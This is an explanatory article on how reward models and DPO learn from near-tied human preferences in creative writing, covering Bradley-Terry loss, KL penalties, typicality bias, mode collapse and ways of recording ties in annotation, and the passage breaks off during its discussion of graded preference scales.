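# Ambiguous and near-tied human preferences in reward model training for creative and other subjective tasks

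## How a reward model learns from pairwise choices, and what counts as a near-tie

In preference training, developers adjust a language model to produce text that people like. Nobody can write down a formula for a good story or a funny joke, so developers collect comparisons. A judge reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one, and the record of that choice is called a preference pair. A reward model, usually a language model with a small extra output layer, learns from many such pairs to score any response. Developers then use these scores to train the model that writes the responses.

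Learning from pairwise choices is most reliable when one response is plainly better. In fiction, poetry, humour and matters of style, many pairs are near-ties, meaning that the person choosing has only a very weak preference or that readers as a group divide almost evenly. The stored record of such a choice usually looks the same as the record of a clear preference.

### From choices to a trained writing model

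*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure in three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good examples of the task. They then sample pairs of answers from it, ask people to choose between them, and fit a reward model to the choices. Finally, the fine-tuned model generates new text, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the fine-tuned model to produce text that scores higher.

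Left unchecked, the last phase would drift towards any text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore charge for the drift. The writing model maximises

average reward − β × (KL divergence from the starting model)

where the KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those it started with. This charge is the KL penalty. A large β keeps the writing model close to its old habits, and a small β lets it chase reward.

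*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) included an early test of reward modelling on story style. A model continued short book excerpts by 24 tokens (words or pieces of words), and hired workers picked the best of four continuations. In one task, they judged the continuations on vivid physical description. People preferred the continuations of a model trained on 5,000 such judgements to the original model's 86% of the time. The team had first tried asking for numerical grades, but people could not make fine distinctions consistently on such a scale. This is a large part of why the field uses comparisons.

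### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

In an invented example, a prompt asks for the opening of a story about a woman waiting for a ferry, and the model writes two versions.

*Ornate:* Evening had spilled its violet ink across the harbour, and the ferry, that slow iron promise, still had not come for Ruth.

*Plain:* The ferry was an hour late. Ruth sat on her suitcase and ate the sandwich she had packed for the crossing.

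Twenty-five readers see both and must choose. Fourteen take the ornate opening and eleven the plain one.

To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses, and Δ = r(A) − r(B) for the difference, the reward gap. The model then sets

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

where σ is the logistic function. A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance for A, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Only the gap carries information. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities as they were, so a score is no absolute grade.

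For the two openings, the share is 14/25, or 56%. Setting σ(Δ) = 14/25 gives e^Δ = 14/11, so Δ = ln(14/11), or about 0.24. This gap is small, and even its sign is uncertain, because a fair coin tossed 25 times produces a split at least as uneven as 14 to 11 about 69% of the time.

A reward model, of course, does not start from shares. It starts from labels, and developers train it by minimising the logistic loss on each one:

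L = −log σ(Δ), with Δ the winner's score minus the loser's

The derivative with respect to the gap is

dL/dΔ = −(1 − σ(Δ))

Training moves against the derivative, so each label pushes the gap Δ up in proportion to 1 − σ(Δ). This push weakens as the gap grows, but it stays above zero at every finite gap. The loss on a single label therefore has no minimum and only approaches zero as the gap goes to infinity.

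The formula has no term for how strongly the judge preferred one text. A reader who found the ornate opening magnificent and a reader who chose it almost at random leave the same label, and at the same score gap both labels push the scores apart equally hard. The push weakens as the model scores the chosen text further above the other, so a near-tie with a gap of 0.24 has about nine times the effect of a clear pair whose gap is already 3.

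If all 25 votes stay in the data, the average loss is −0.56 log σ(Δ) − 0.44 log σ(−Δ). Its derivative is σ(Δ) − 0.56, which reaches zero at the gap of 0.24. The votes for the plain opening keep the gap from growing past this point, as it would with a single label. In the table below, positive numbers mean the gap moves in favour of the ornate opening, and negative numbers mean it moves back.

| Gap (ornate minus plain) | Predicted share for ornate | Push from one label, "ornate wins" | Average push from all 25 votes |
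|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | +0.50 | +0.06 |
| 0.24 | 56% | +0.44 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | +0.27 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 95% | +0.05 | −0.39 |
| 5 | 99% | +0.01 | −0.43 |

Most preference datasets hold only one or a few labels per pair, so the third column is closer to ordinary practice than the fourth. A single label may also favour the worse option. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) give an example in which option A has a true score of 1, while B and C have 0. The data compare A with B a thousand times and A with C once. With probability 0.27, C wins that one comparison, and a complete fit then places C infinitely far above A. A policy optimised on the fitted scores would choose C, even though its true score is 0. A misleading label is more likely for the two ferry openings, where a single reader drawn from the 25 contradicts the majority with probability 0.44.

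In practice, the gap between the two scores stays finite. Developers commonly pass over the data only once because, as Zhu and colleagues note, performance on fresh comparisons tends to deteriorate after that. A neural network also scores every text with the same parameters, so labels on other pairs affect this gap too. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) argues that the standard procedure holds up partly because this incomplete fitting keeps the reward model from reaching the extreme scores that would best fit its win-or-loss labels, which in turn keeps the writing model closer to its starting point. However, the gap's final size depends on the learning rate, the number of passes and the neighbouring data, not on how strongly anyone preferred the ornate opening.

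### DPO, the route without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the writing model on preference pairs in one step. Rafailov and colleagues begin from a known result about the penalised objective above. For any reward r, the best possible writing model gives each response a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × e^(r/β)

Taking logarithms and solving for r expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities: r equals β times the log of the ratio between new and starting probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so that term cancels, leaving

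Δ = β × [log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))]

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the model it started from. DPO puts this gap into the same logistic loss. Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen text and lowers that of the rejected text, and the factor 1 − σ(Δ) again sets the size of the step. DPO requires no separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

The convenience has a drawback for weak preferences, because the endless push now acts directly on the writing model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a pair where 80% of people would prefer A. If only a few people vote, all of them may choose A, making the observed share 100%. The best fit to that share gives B a probability of zero, however strong the KL penalty is.

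Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove a general version of this result for data in which no response appears in more than one pair. A larger β slows the approach to the extreme but does not prevent it. The loss also constrains only the relative odds of the two texts, so the chosen text can become improbable too, while probability shifts to text that nobody judged. The proof gives every response its own free parameter, which no real network has. But its condition on the data is realistic for creative writing, where a given story rarely appears in more than one comparison.

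### Three kinds of near-tie

A share near one half can arise in quite different ways, and the Bradley-Terry formula fits all of them equally well. One interpretation is that every reader wavers. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) shows that if each response's score carries independent Gumbel-distributed noise, the chance that A comes out ahead is exactly σ(Δ). Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues instead define the probability over people, so the only chance element is which person gets the question, and each person may be entirely sure. A share of 56% could therefore come from 25 hesitant readers or from 25 decided ones.

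In some near-ties, the reader can barely tell the texts apart, as with two paraphrases of one sentence or two jokes that differ by a synonym. The same reader may well reverse the choice if asked again the next day, and the choice depends on details that have little to do with quality, such as which text was on the left or which was a few words longer.

Other pairs differ in obvious ways, but their merits balance for each reader. The ornate opening has atmosphere, for example, while the plain one has a character. A reader can describe both strengths in detail and still have no overall preference. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) cites concision against completeness as such a trade-off and calls a scalar reward "especially crude" for these tasks.

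A contested pair is a near-tie only when readers' votes are pooled. Each reader has a clear preference and would give the same answer if asked again, but half of them love the violet ink and the other half stop reading when they reach it. More votes from the same population do not break the tie, and a text halfway between the two might please neither group.

One forced vote per reader cannot separate these cases, but letting readers abstain reveals more. Suppose the 25 readers judge the openings again and may now answer "no preference". Eight choose the ornate one, six choose the plain one, and eleven abstain, so nearly half of the forced votes came from readers with no preference to report. If the other fourteen made the same choices both times, the eleven abstainers must have split six to five in the forced vote.

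These two openings are easy to tell apart, so most of the eleven probably found them equally good. The eight and the six disagree, and if their preferences are firm, the pair is contested among them. To find out whether they are firm, researchers would have to ask how strong each preference is or repeat the comparison.

The distinction affects what a score can mean. In a contested pair, the 0.24 gap reflects how many people chose the ornate opening, not a shared perception that it is 0.24 better. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) makes the point more generally. Comparison data encode a set of preference probabilities, which need not come from hidden scores. Bradley-Terry training finds the model in its own family that lies closest to those probabilities, whether or not any scores produced them.

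Much of this information is lost before training. Some developers ask judges how strongly they prefer a response. Amini and colleagues report that Llama 2's developers used a scale from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure". But according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the most common practice is to reduce such answers to chosen and rejected. Margins and soft labels can be used to include the strength of a preference in the loss, and models with a tie outcome, such as the one in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024), can account for judges who abstain.

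### Why subjective tasks produce more near-ties

If one response to an arithmetic problem is correct and the other is wrong, and two judges disagree about which is better, checking the answers will show which judge is wrong. Near-ties still occur in arithmetic, for instance between two correct solutions, but correctness settles many of the comparisons. A request for a story opening has many good answers, and when two judges differ in taste, no check can show that either is wrong.

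The way developers gather pairs adds to the problem, because both responses usually come from the same model and tend to share its fluency, habits and faults. Ziegler and colleagues noted early on that their questions had no unambiguous ground truth, "especially for pairs of similar outputs", and that such pairs played a large part in the training. On four-way choices about positive sentiment and about summaries, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They agreed with the hired workers on 46% of summaries and only 38% of sentiment questions. These figures do not translate directly to pairs, since a choice among four leaves more room for a close second, but they came from people who understood the task and were trying to be consistent.

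Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tested how well a widely used reward model predicts the share of people who prefer each response. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs from six public datasets. The model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 on the 44 pairs whose prompts had a single correct answer, but at only 0.57 on the 106 pairs with several acceptable answers. Correlation can fall simply because the true shares cluster near the middle, but the average error also rose, from 16 percentage points to 26, so clustering is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The correlation was about the same for paraphrases (0.63) as for distinguishable responses (0.64), though only 26 pairs were paraphrases. The test is small, relies on three people's estimates and includes little fiction, but it suggests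 that open-ended prompts reduce a reward model's accuracy more than near-identical wording does.

Zhao warns that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the model may learn coarse lessons about format and miss subtle distinctions, while pairs that are too similar produce noisy and expensive labels. Those subtle distinctions are most of what a writing model has to learn, and they are found in the pairs on which readers hesitate or disagree.

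## How weak preferences become a fixed style

A writing model trained on near-ties can end up with a strong, uniform style that few readers asked for. Labels on near-ties may favour one kind of text by chance, because of which readers and texts are in the dataset, or because many judges slightly prefer it. More data removes the chance effects but not the shared preference. Optimisation then amplifies whatever preference the reward model has learned.

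### Accidents and shared leanings

Suppose a dataset contains 100 near-tied pairs in which one opening mentions the weather and the other does not, and readers choose at random. The weather opening should win about 50 times, with a standard deviation of 5. There is about a 5.7% chance of a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40. Texts differ in many other properties, such as the length of the first sentence or the presence of dialogue. If 1,000 such properties each had a separate set of 100 random choices, about 57 would split this unevenly by chance. In the labels, these splits would look the same as real preferences. A 60% share corresponds to a reward gap of ln(60/40), or 0.41, which is larger than the gap of 0.24 between the two ferry openings.

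With 10,000 pairs for each property, the standard deviation falls to half a percentage point, and a 60–40 split by chance becomes practically impossible. Random labels therefore cancel out with enough data, but creative-writing datasets often have far too little, since the two responses may differ in a particular stylistic choice in only a few dozen pairs. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a similar problem in evaluation, where a majority vote is "a fragile artifact of the specific annotator sample" when agreement is near chance.

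A shared leaning does not average out as more readers are sampled. If 56% of all readers prefer ornate openings, a larger sample only brings the observed share closer to 56%. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that mechanisms of this kind persist as preference data grow, and that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve them.

Sample size also doesn't indicate whether the leaning is good. Readers may enjoy ornament, or ornament may be a spurious feature, one that correlates with being preferred but doesn't make the text better. Theoretical work on DPO, covered in the discussion of training on ties, examines how such features enter a model.

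### How optimisation enlarges a small gap

DPO starts from the exact solution to the penalised objective. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. For each response, set the derivative of the objective to zero, with a multiplier λ that keeps the probabilities summing to one:

r − β × (log(π/π₀) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for log π gives log π₀ + r/β plus a constant. The constant cancels when two responses are compared, so

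new odds = starting odds × e^(Δ/β)

The Bradley-Terry model turns the same gap into odds of e^Δ. The two expressions differ only in the division by β, which is often well below 1. For the ferry openings, e^Δ gives the readers' odds of 14 to 11. Dividing by β = 0.1 raises the exponent from 0.24 to 2.4 and the odds to about 11 to 1. A model that started out writing both openings equally often would end up writing the ornate one about 92% of the time, although only 56% of readers prefer it.

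| β | Ornate share, starting from 50% | Ornate share, starting from 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 52% |
| 0.2 | 77% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 88% |
| 0.05 | 99% | 99% |

The reward gap is the same in every row. In the last column, the starting model slightly favours the plain opening, but a small β overrides this. Training amplifies accidental preferences in the same way. If a reward model fully learned the 60–40 split over weather that arose by chance, 98% of outputs would open with the weather at β = 0.1.

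The calculation also works for kinds of text. If all ornate openings have one score and all plain openings another, the odds between the two groups change by the same factor. Applying the calculation to groups is more realistic than applying it to single responses, because two complete responses rarely start with similar probabilities. In experiments with Llama-2-7B, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024, *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*) found that the starting model usually gave one response in a pair nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect this is due to differences in length, since a text's probability tends to shrink with every added token.

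Xiao and colleagues also show that the model's output matches readers' preferences only when the penalty β equals 1 and the starting model gives the responses equal probability. Without any penalty, the best model produces only the majority's choice, even when the split is 51–49. Both results hold for a reward model that represents every preference exactly, so neither depends on errors in it.

Xiao and colleagues call the mismatch an algorithmic bias, but whether it is a fault depends on the aim. Suppose each reader asks for one opening and the model cannot distinguish between readers. If it always writes the ornate version, 56% of readers get the one they prefer. If it writes the ornate version 56% of the time, only about 51% do, because some readers who prefer each style receive the other. Always writing the majority's choice therefore makes sense for a single request. It becomes a problem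 when one person reads many stories from the model, or when many people publish them, because the stories are less varied. A reward that scores one text at a time cannot measure this loss of variety.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the problem to maximising expected reward, which pushes a model towards a few outcomes even when others are of comparable quality. The KL penalty counteracts this pressure without removing its cause, so developers must tune it carefully. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* similarly finds that when regularisation is weak, the distribution that training aims for is already narrow. Better exploration would not help in that case, because even a perfectly trained model would produce little variety.

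The percentages in the table are for the end point of training. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually stop earlier, which reduces the distortion. Even so, training still moves the model towards those percentages.

### Typicality bias as a tie-breaker

So far the direction of the leaning has been arbitrary. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that most preference datasets would lean in a specific direction because of typicality bias, the tendency of judges to prefer the more familiar and predictable of two otherwise equal texts. The argument starts from findings in cognitive psychology that people tend to like what they have encountered before and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

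To measure familiarity, Zhang and colleagues use a base model, meaning a language model before any fine-tuning. Such a model has learned to predict an enormous body of writing, so it gives conventional text a higher probability. They then write the reward for a response y as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y) + ε

Here r_true is the response's real quality, π_ref(y) is its probability under the base model, and α is the strength of the bias. The noise term ε depends only on the prompt. The derivation also uses π_ref as the starting model for optimisation, although developers usually start from a fine-tuned model.

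Substituting this reward into the exact solution gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × e^([r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)]/β)

The noise term has gone because it is the same for every response to a prompt. The account therefore covers the shared leaning only and leaves out accidental ones. Since e^((α/β) log π_ref(y)) is simply π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β, the two factors that contain π_ref combine:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × e^(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

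With no bias, γ is 1 and the base probabilities are used unchanged. Any positive α makes γ larger than 1, which shifts probability from unlikely texts to likely ones, much as a lower sampling temperature does. When one response is clearly better, the quality factor can outweigh this effect. When responses are equally good, the quality factor is the same for all of them, so only typicality affects which is more probable. Zhang and colleagues therefore call typicality a tie-breaker, and they note that the argument also holds when responses are only approximately equal in quality. As γ grows, output within the tied group approaches the single most probable text. This is an extreme form of mode collapse, in which a model's output narrows to a few answers when many would be equally good.

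For an invented example, suppose a prompt asks only for the name of the woman at the ferry. The base model answers "Ruth" with probability 0.6 and "Ines" with probability 0.4, each name is one token, and the two names are equally good. Take α = 0.57, one of the values that Zhang and colleagues estimated:

| β | γ | Share for "Ruth" |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 1 | 60% |
| 1 | 1.57 | 65% |
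| 0.1 | 6.7 | 94% |

These figures are illustrative, because the estimated α applies to the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole response. The two are identical for a one-token answer, but in a 100-token story, changing the name moves the average only a hundredth as much as it moves the total. The effective exponent for that choice at β = 0.1 is 1.057, and "Ruth" rises from 60% to about 61%.

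The bias should therefore matter most for qualities that run through a whole text, such as register or sentence rhythm. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites typicality bias as a root cause of mode collapse. By this arithmetic, though, a bias of the measured size would do little to concentrate names within long stories.

### The test on HelpSteer

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in real judgements using HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then tested whether the difference in average log-probability predicted which answer was rated more helpful.

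More typical responses tended to get higher ratings. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An increase of one standard deviation in relative typicality multiplied the odds of the higher rating by 1.42 with Llama and 1.47 with GLM. Moving from one standard deviation below the average difference in typicality to one above it raised the chance of getting the higher rating by 17 to 19 percentage points. The estimates of α were slightly lower, at 0.46 and 0.49, in all 28,283 available pairs after adjusting for correctness.

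Zhang and colleagues also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and scored them with five base models. The preferred response was the more probable one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the dataset and model. This evidence is weaker because the responses in a pair could differ in correctness. GPT-4 also labeled one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, so that result cannot establish a human bias.

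All these figures come from the October 2025 revision. The ICML 2026 abstract of *Verbalized Sampling* keeps the main claim that typicality bias is a "fundamental, pervasive data-level driver" of mode collapse. The paper is named after the prompting method it proposes as a remedy.

For fiction, a bias of this size would be just large enough to produce near-ties that lean one way. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) studied short stories from two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. In one set of story pairs, the two stories differed in predictability by an average of 0.40 nats (natural-log units) per token. Multiplying by 0.57 gives a reward gap of 0.23, or a 56% preference for the more predictable story, which is almost the same as the split over the ferry openings. This calculation assumes that an estimate from assistant answers also applies to stories,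 which nobody has shown.

Nik Khah and Bahreini measured typicality bias in fiction, but with language models as judges. Near even odds, α = 0.57 would mean a shift of about 14 percentage points per nat. With length held fixed, the OLMo-2 base model favoured the more predictable story by 5.7 points per nat when asked which was better. Zephyr's base model leaned 2.4 points per nat the other way, with an interval that included zero. Training barely changed these preferences. No trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by even one point on an average pair, although with only ten prompts, growth of up to about 2.7 points could not be ruled out. These results do not measure what human readers prefer, but they give little reason to assume a strong typicality bias in model judges' labels for stories.

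### Equal correctness and equal quality

The inference from HelpSteer depends on treating correctness as a stand-in for quality, but correctness hardly applies to a story opening. Even where it does apply, two answers can contain the same facts while one is clearer, more complete or better organised. A base model is likely to give clear, grammatical prose a higher probability than muddled prose, so any merit that the correctness rating misses can be counted in α as if it were bias. The regression on matched pairs also has no separate term for length or formatting, so a preference for either could contribute to α.

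The same difficulty arises with formatting in a small human study in *Judging the Judges* (2026). Two people read 30 pairs of responses and chose the one with markdown formatting in 57% of their 60 verdicts. Four of five model judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often. *Judging the Judges* counts a model's preference as bias when human readers do not share it. This definition works for judging models, but it does not show whether the human preference is itself a bias or a sensible response to text that is easier to read. With a margin of error of about 13 points, the sample was also too small to establish that the two readers preferred markdown at all.

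Another problem is that the typicality term adds the same reward for each unit of log-probability, from garbled text to the most predictable text possible. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite earlier work in which the quality of generated text fell at both ends of the likelihood range. A single α fitted across ordinary answers could mostly reflect the lower end, where more probable text is better. It may not hold for pairs of polished stories, where typicality is supposed to break the tie.

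A more direct test would use pairs of stories that experienced readers had rated equal after careful reading. If other judges, working at the usual speed, still chose the more predictable story more often, their preference would be less likely to reflect real merit. The HelpSteer result shows that more typical answers receive higher ratings among equally correct answers, but it doesn't show how much of that advantage is bias.

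### Evidence that outputs have narrowed

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 language models and reported detailed results for 25. They sampled 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from Infinity-Chat, a collection of real user queries. They then compared the responses using the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is closer to 1 for more similar texts. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8. Responses from different models were also alike, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced an identical motto for a social media page.

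The best-known example from Jiang and colleagues is the prompt "Write a metaphor about time". The responses formed a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver" on a two-dimensional map.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute this description. They collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses, with a long tail of less common images, though the shares overlap because some responses offered several metaphors. In 2,150 of the original responses, which they also labelled, the river's share was 90.2% and the weaving group's only 3.3%. The responses therefore concentrate heavily on one idea rather than forming two clusters. Time was also a favourable topic for finding similar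 responses, since of the twelve topics they tried, it produced the least varied responses within individual models. The current caption in *Artificial Hivemind* refers more cautiously to "two visually prominent regions".

The similarity threshold of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a matched baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* gives random pairs of responses as a reference, with similarities between 0.1 and 0.2, but its current text says that these are not a matched baseline. Most of them answer different requests and so share neither topic nor format. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In *Artificial Hivemind*, 61.2% of all same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8, even under a sampling method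 intended to increase variety. High similarity was therefore still two to three times as common as in the stricter comparison.

That remaining difference may understate how much style the models share, because the comparison pairs also came from language models and any common phrasing habits would raise the baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues say that only human responses could settle this. They tried to collect some, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and did not use them. Without a human baseline, the popularity of the river metaphor is also hard to interpret, because the comparison is ancient and people asked for a metaphor about time might also choose it most often. Newer models still give similar responses, with an average within-model similarity of 0.805.

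Neither study isolates near-tied labels as the cause of the narrowing. Jiang and colleagues leave causal analysis to later work, but mention pretraining data, alignment, memorisation and contamination as possible causes. Schaeffer and colleagues examine the measurements without investigating what produced them.

Studies that follow models through training suggest that preference labels are not the only cause of lost variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tracked two lineages through the same sequence of stages. One lost most of its variety during DPO, and the other during supervised fine-tuning, when a model imitates example answers and no one compares pairs. Fine-tuning also doesn't always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models produce more varied output than the texts they are meant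 to match, and that fine-tuning can correct either too much or too little variety.

Nik Khah and Bahreini's story-writing results bear more directly on style. They scored each story with the base model of the other family, which shared no training with the model that wrote it. Zephyr's stories were 24.9% less surprising per token after supervised fine-tuning and 24.0% less surprising after DPO. For OLMo-2, the reductions were 9.2% and 7.0%. If preference training had made the stories more typical in general, the DPO stories should have been more predictable to the outside model than the fine-tuned ones, but they were slightly less predictable.

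However, the stories were more predictable to each family's own trained model after DPO than before. For Zephyr, part of this increase is built into the measure, because its DPO model both wrote and scored the stories. The OLMo-2 comparison avoids this problem because the final model, which scored the stories, came from a later training stage. Preference training in OLMo-2 seems to have strengthened a style particular to the family, beyond the general predictability that imitation had already produced.

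To find out how much near-ties contribute to such a style, researchers would have to train writing models from the same starting point on the same pairs and change only the near-tied labels. One model could learn from the original choices and another from random ones, repeated with several random draws. If the runs with original labels moved towards one style while those with random labels moved in different directions, the likely cause would be a shared leaning in the original choices.

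## Collecting judgements so that weak preferences stay visible

Such an experiment depends on knowing which labels belong to near-ties, and a single forced vote does not record that. Developers can keep more of this information by letting readers abstain, asking how strong a preference is, showing each pair to more readers, or asking about separate qualities. These methods all take time or money, and careless readers can misuse some of them.

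### Forced choice or "no preference"

Some developers force a choice even though this hides readers with no preference, such as the eleven abstainers in the ferry example. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA dataset whose annotators had no tie option. The team wanted to stop annotators from avoiding a choice and make them look harder at small differences.

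Survey research lends some support to the worry that raters will use a tie option to avoid effort. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (2002) analysed nine experiments in three household surveys and found that a "no opinion" option appealed most to people with the least education and people who put little effort into answering. It also appealed more later in the survey. Leaving the option out did not make answers less consistent over time. But a reader can study two story openings carefully and still find them equally good, and forcing a choice then only adds an arbitrary vote. Food researchers face the same problem in taste comparisons, and the review *Sensory Analysis and Consumer Research in New Meat Products Development* (2021) recommends offering "no preference" because it makes the results easier to interpret.

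Forcing a choice also doesn't ensure that people read the answers carefully. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) describe a French government website where the public compares chatbots, and they warn that some visitors may vote on length, tone or formatting without reading both answers carefully. A forced vote cast this way looks the same as a considered one. With a tie option, developers can at least spot a reader who chooses it far more often than others do on the same pairs. They can also include a pair with an obvious winner and exclude anyone who gets it wrong.

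Language models acting as judges can also overuse the tie option. In *GenArena* (2026), a model comparing generated images called a tie in nearly 40% of the pairs where people had a clear favourite. Forcing a choice raised its accuracy on pairs with a clear favourite from 54.9% to 83.9%. But a tie is always wrong on such pairs, so the result gives no reason to force a choice on pairs that people consider equal.

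"No preference" can mean several things, so it helps to give annotators a separate option for each. In a labelling task from *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators could answer "tie" when both responses were equally good, or "both bad / cannot judge". For story openings, "tie" identifies a near-tie between texts worth learning from, while "both bad / cannot judge" may only mean that both openings are dull.

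### How common ties are

*TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) counted ties in two versions of UltraFeedback and in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) studied Arena votes for each pair of models. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) also reports human ties, from 87 people who compared chatbot answers written with and without access to their personal information.

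| Data | Judge | What counts as a tie | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (Guo and colleagues) | GPT-4 | Identical quality scores | 17.0% |
| UltraFeedback, binarised (Guo and colleagues) | GPT-4 | Identical quality scores | 12.1% |
| Chatbot Arena conversations (Guo and colleagues) | Website visitors | A vote for a tie | 29.4% |
| Chatbot Arena, model pairs with at least 200 decisive votes (Lee) | Website visitors | A vote for a tie | 11.4% (median) |
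| Answers with and without memory (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | The users themselves | "About the same" | 18.0% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference (Wang and colleagues) | Hired annotators | Forced grades that average to about zero | 22% |

These rates measure different things. The two Arena figures differ partly because one is a share of all votes and the other is a median across model pairs. Guo and colleagues also do not say whether their figure includes votes that rated both answers as bad.

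The ties in UltraFeedback depend on how finely GPT-4 scored the answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) illustrates this with 7,000 pairs of responses. When a model judge scored each response separately, using only about 20 distinct values, 59.8% of the pairs tied. When it compared the two responses directly, 3.9% tied. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores tied but a reference measure favoured one response. The direct comparison picked that response 78.5% of the time, so the coarse scale caused many of the ties.

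The binarised version of UltraFeedback converts scores into preferred and rejected answers, even when the scores are tied. Guo and colleagues give the example of two answers about the dancer Ninette de Valois that both scored 8.5 and differed only in order and format. The dataset still lists one as preferred, so a model trained on it learns from a preference that isn't in the judge's scores.

Human ties in the Arena appear to reflect how closely matched two models are. For each pair of models, Lee calculated a preference margin, the distance between one model's share of decisive votes and 50%. The tie rate correlated with this margin at −0.575, and the median tie rate was 21.1% among pairs with margins of 0.10 or less. If visitors chose "tie" only to save effort, ties would probably not be more common between evenly matched models. The main analysis covers only 34 model pairs, so the exact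 correlation is uncertain.

How researchers handle ties changes both the measured margin and the number of judgements needed to detect it. Lee's main analysis drops ties. An appendix also tests giving each side half a vote and counting every tie against one designated model. The tenth-percentile margin is 0.133 without ties, 0.105 with half-votes and 0.093 with the pessimistic count. According to the appendix, detecting these margins with 90% power (a 90% chance of finding a real preference) takes 186, 300 and 385 judgements respectively. Lee's own formula gives about 149, 239 and 304, but either way the requirement roughly doubles from the first method to the last. The formula also assumes that every judgement has the variance of a coin flip. Half-votes have less variance, so the formula overstates the number needed when ties count as halves.

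When the 25 ferry readers could abstain, eight chose the ornate opening, six chose the plain one and eleven had no preference. The ornate opening gets 57% if ties are dropped and 54% if each tie counts as half a vote for each opening. If ties count against it, it gets 32%, which would make the plain opening a clear winner although fewer people chose it. A dataset that stores all three counts lets later users decide how to treat ties.

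### Grades of preference

A graded scale asks how much better the chosen text is. This adds little work, since the reader has already compared the two.

For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA had three to five annotators judge each of more than 40,000 pairs of responses. Annotators could call either response "slightly better", "better" or "much better", which the team coded as 1, 2 and 3, using negative numbers when the first response was preferred. They could not choose a tie, but they could mark both responses as invalid. For each pair, the team kept the three grades closest to each other, averaged them and rounded to the nearest whole number. It discarded the pair if those three grades spanned more than two points, since that suggested an overly subjective task or an annotator who had missed something. Pairs that rounded to zero stayed in the public dataset,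 but the team did not train reward models on them.

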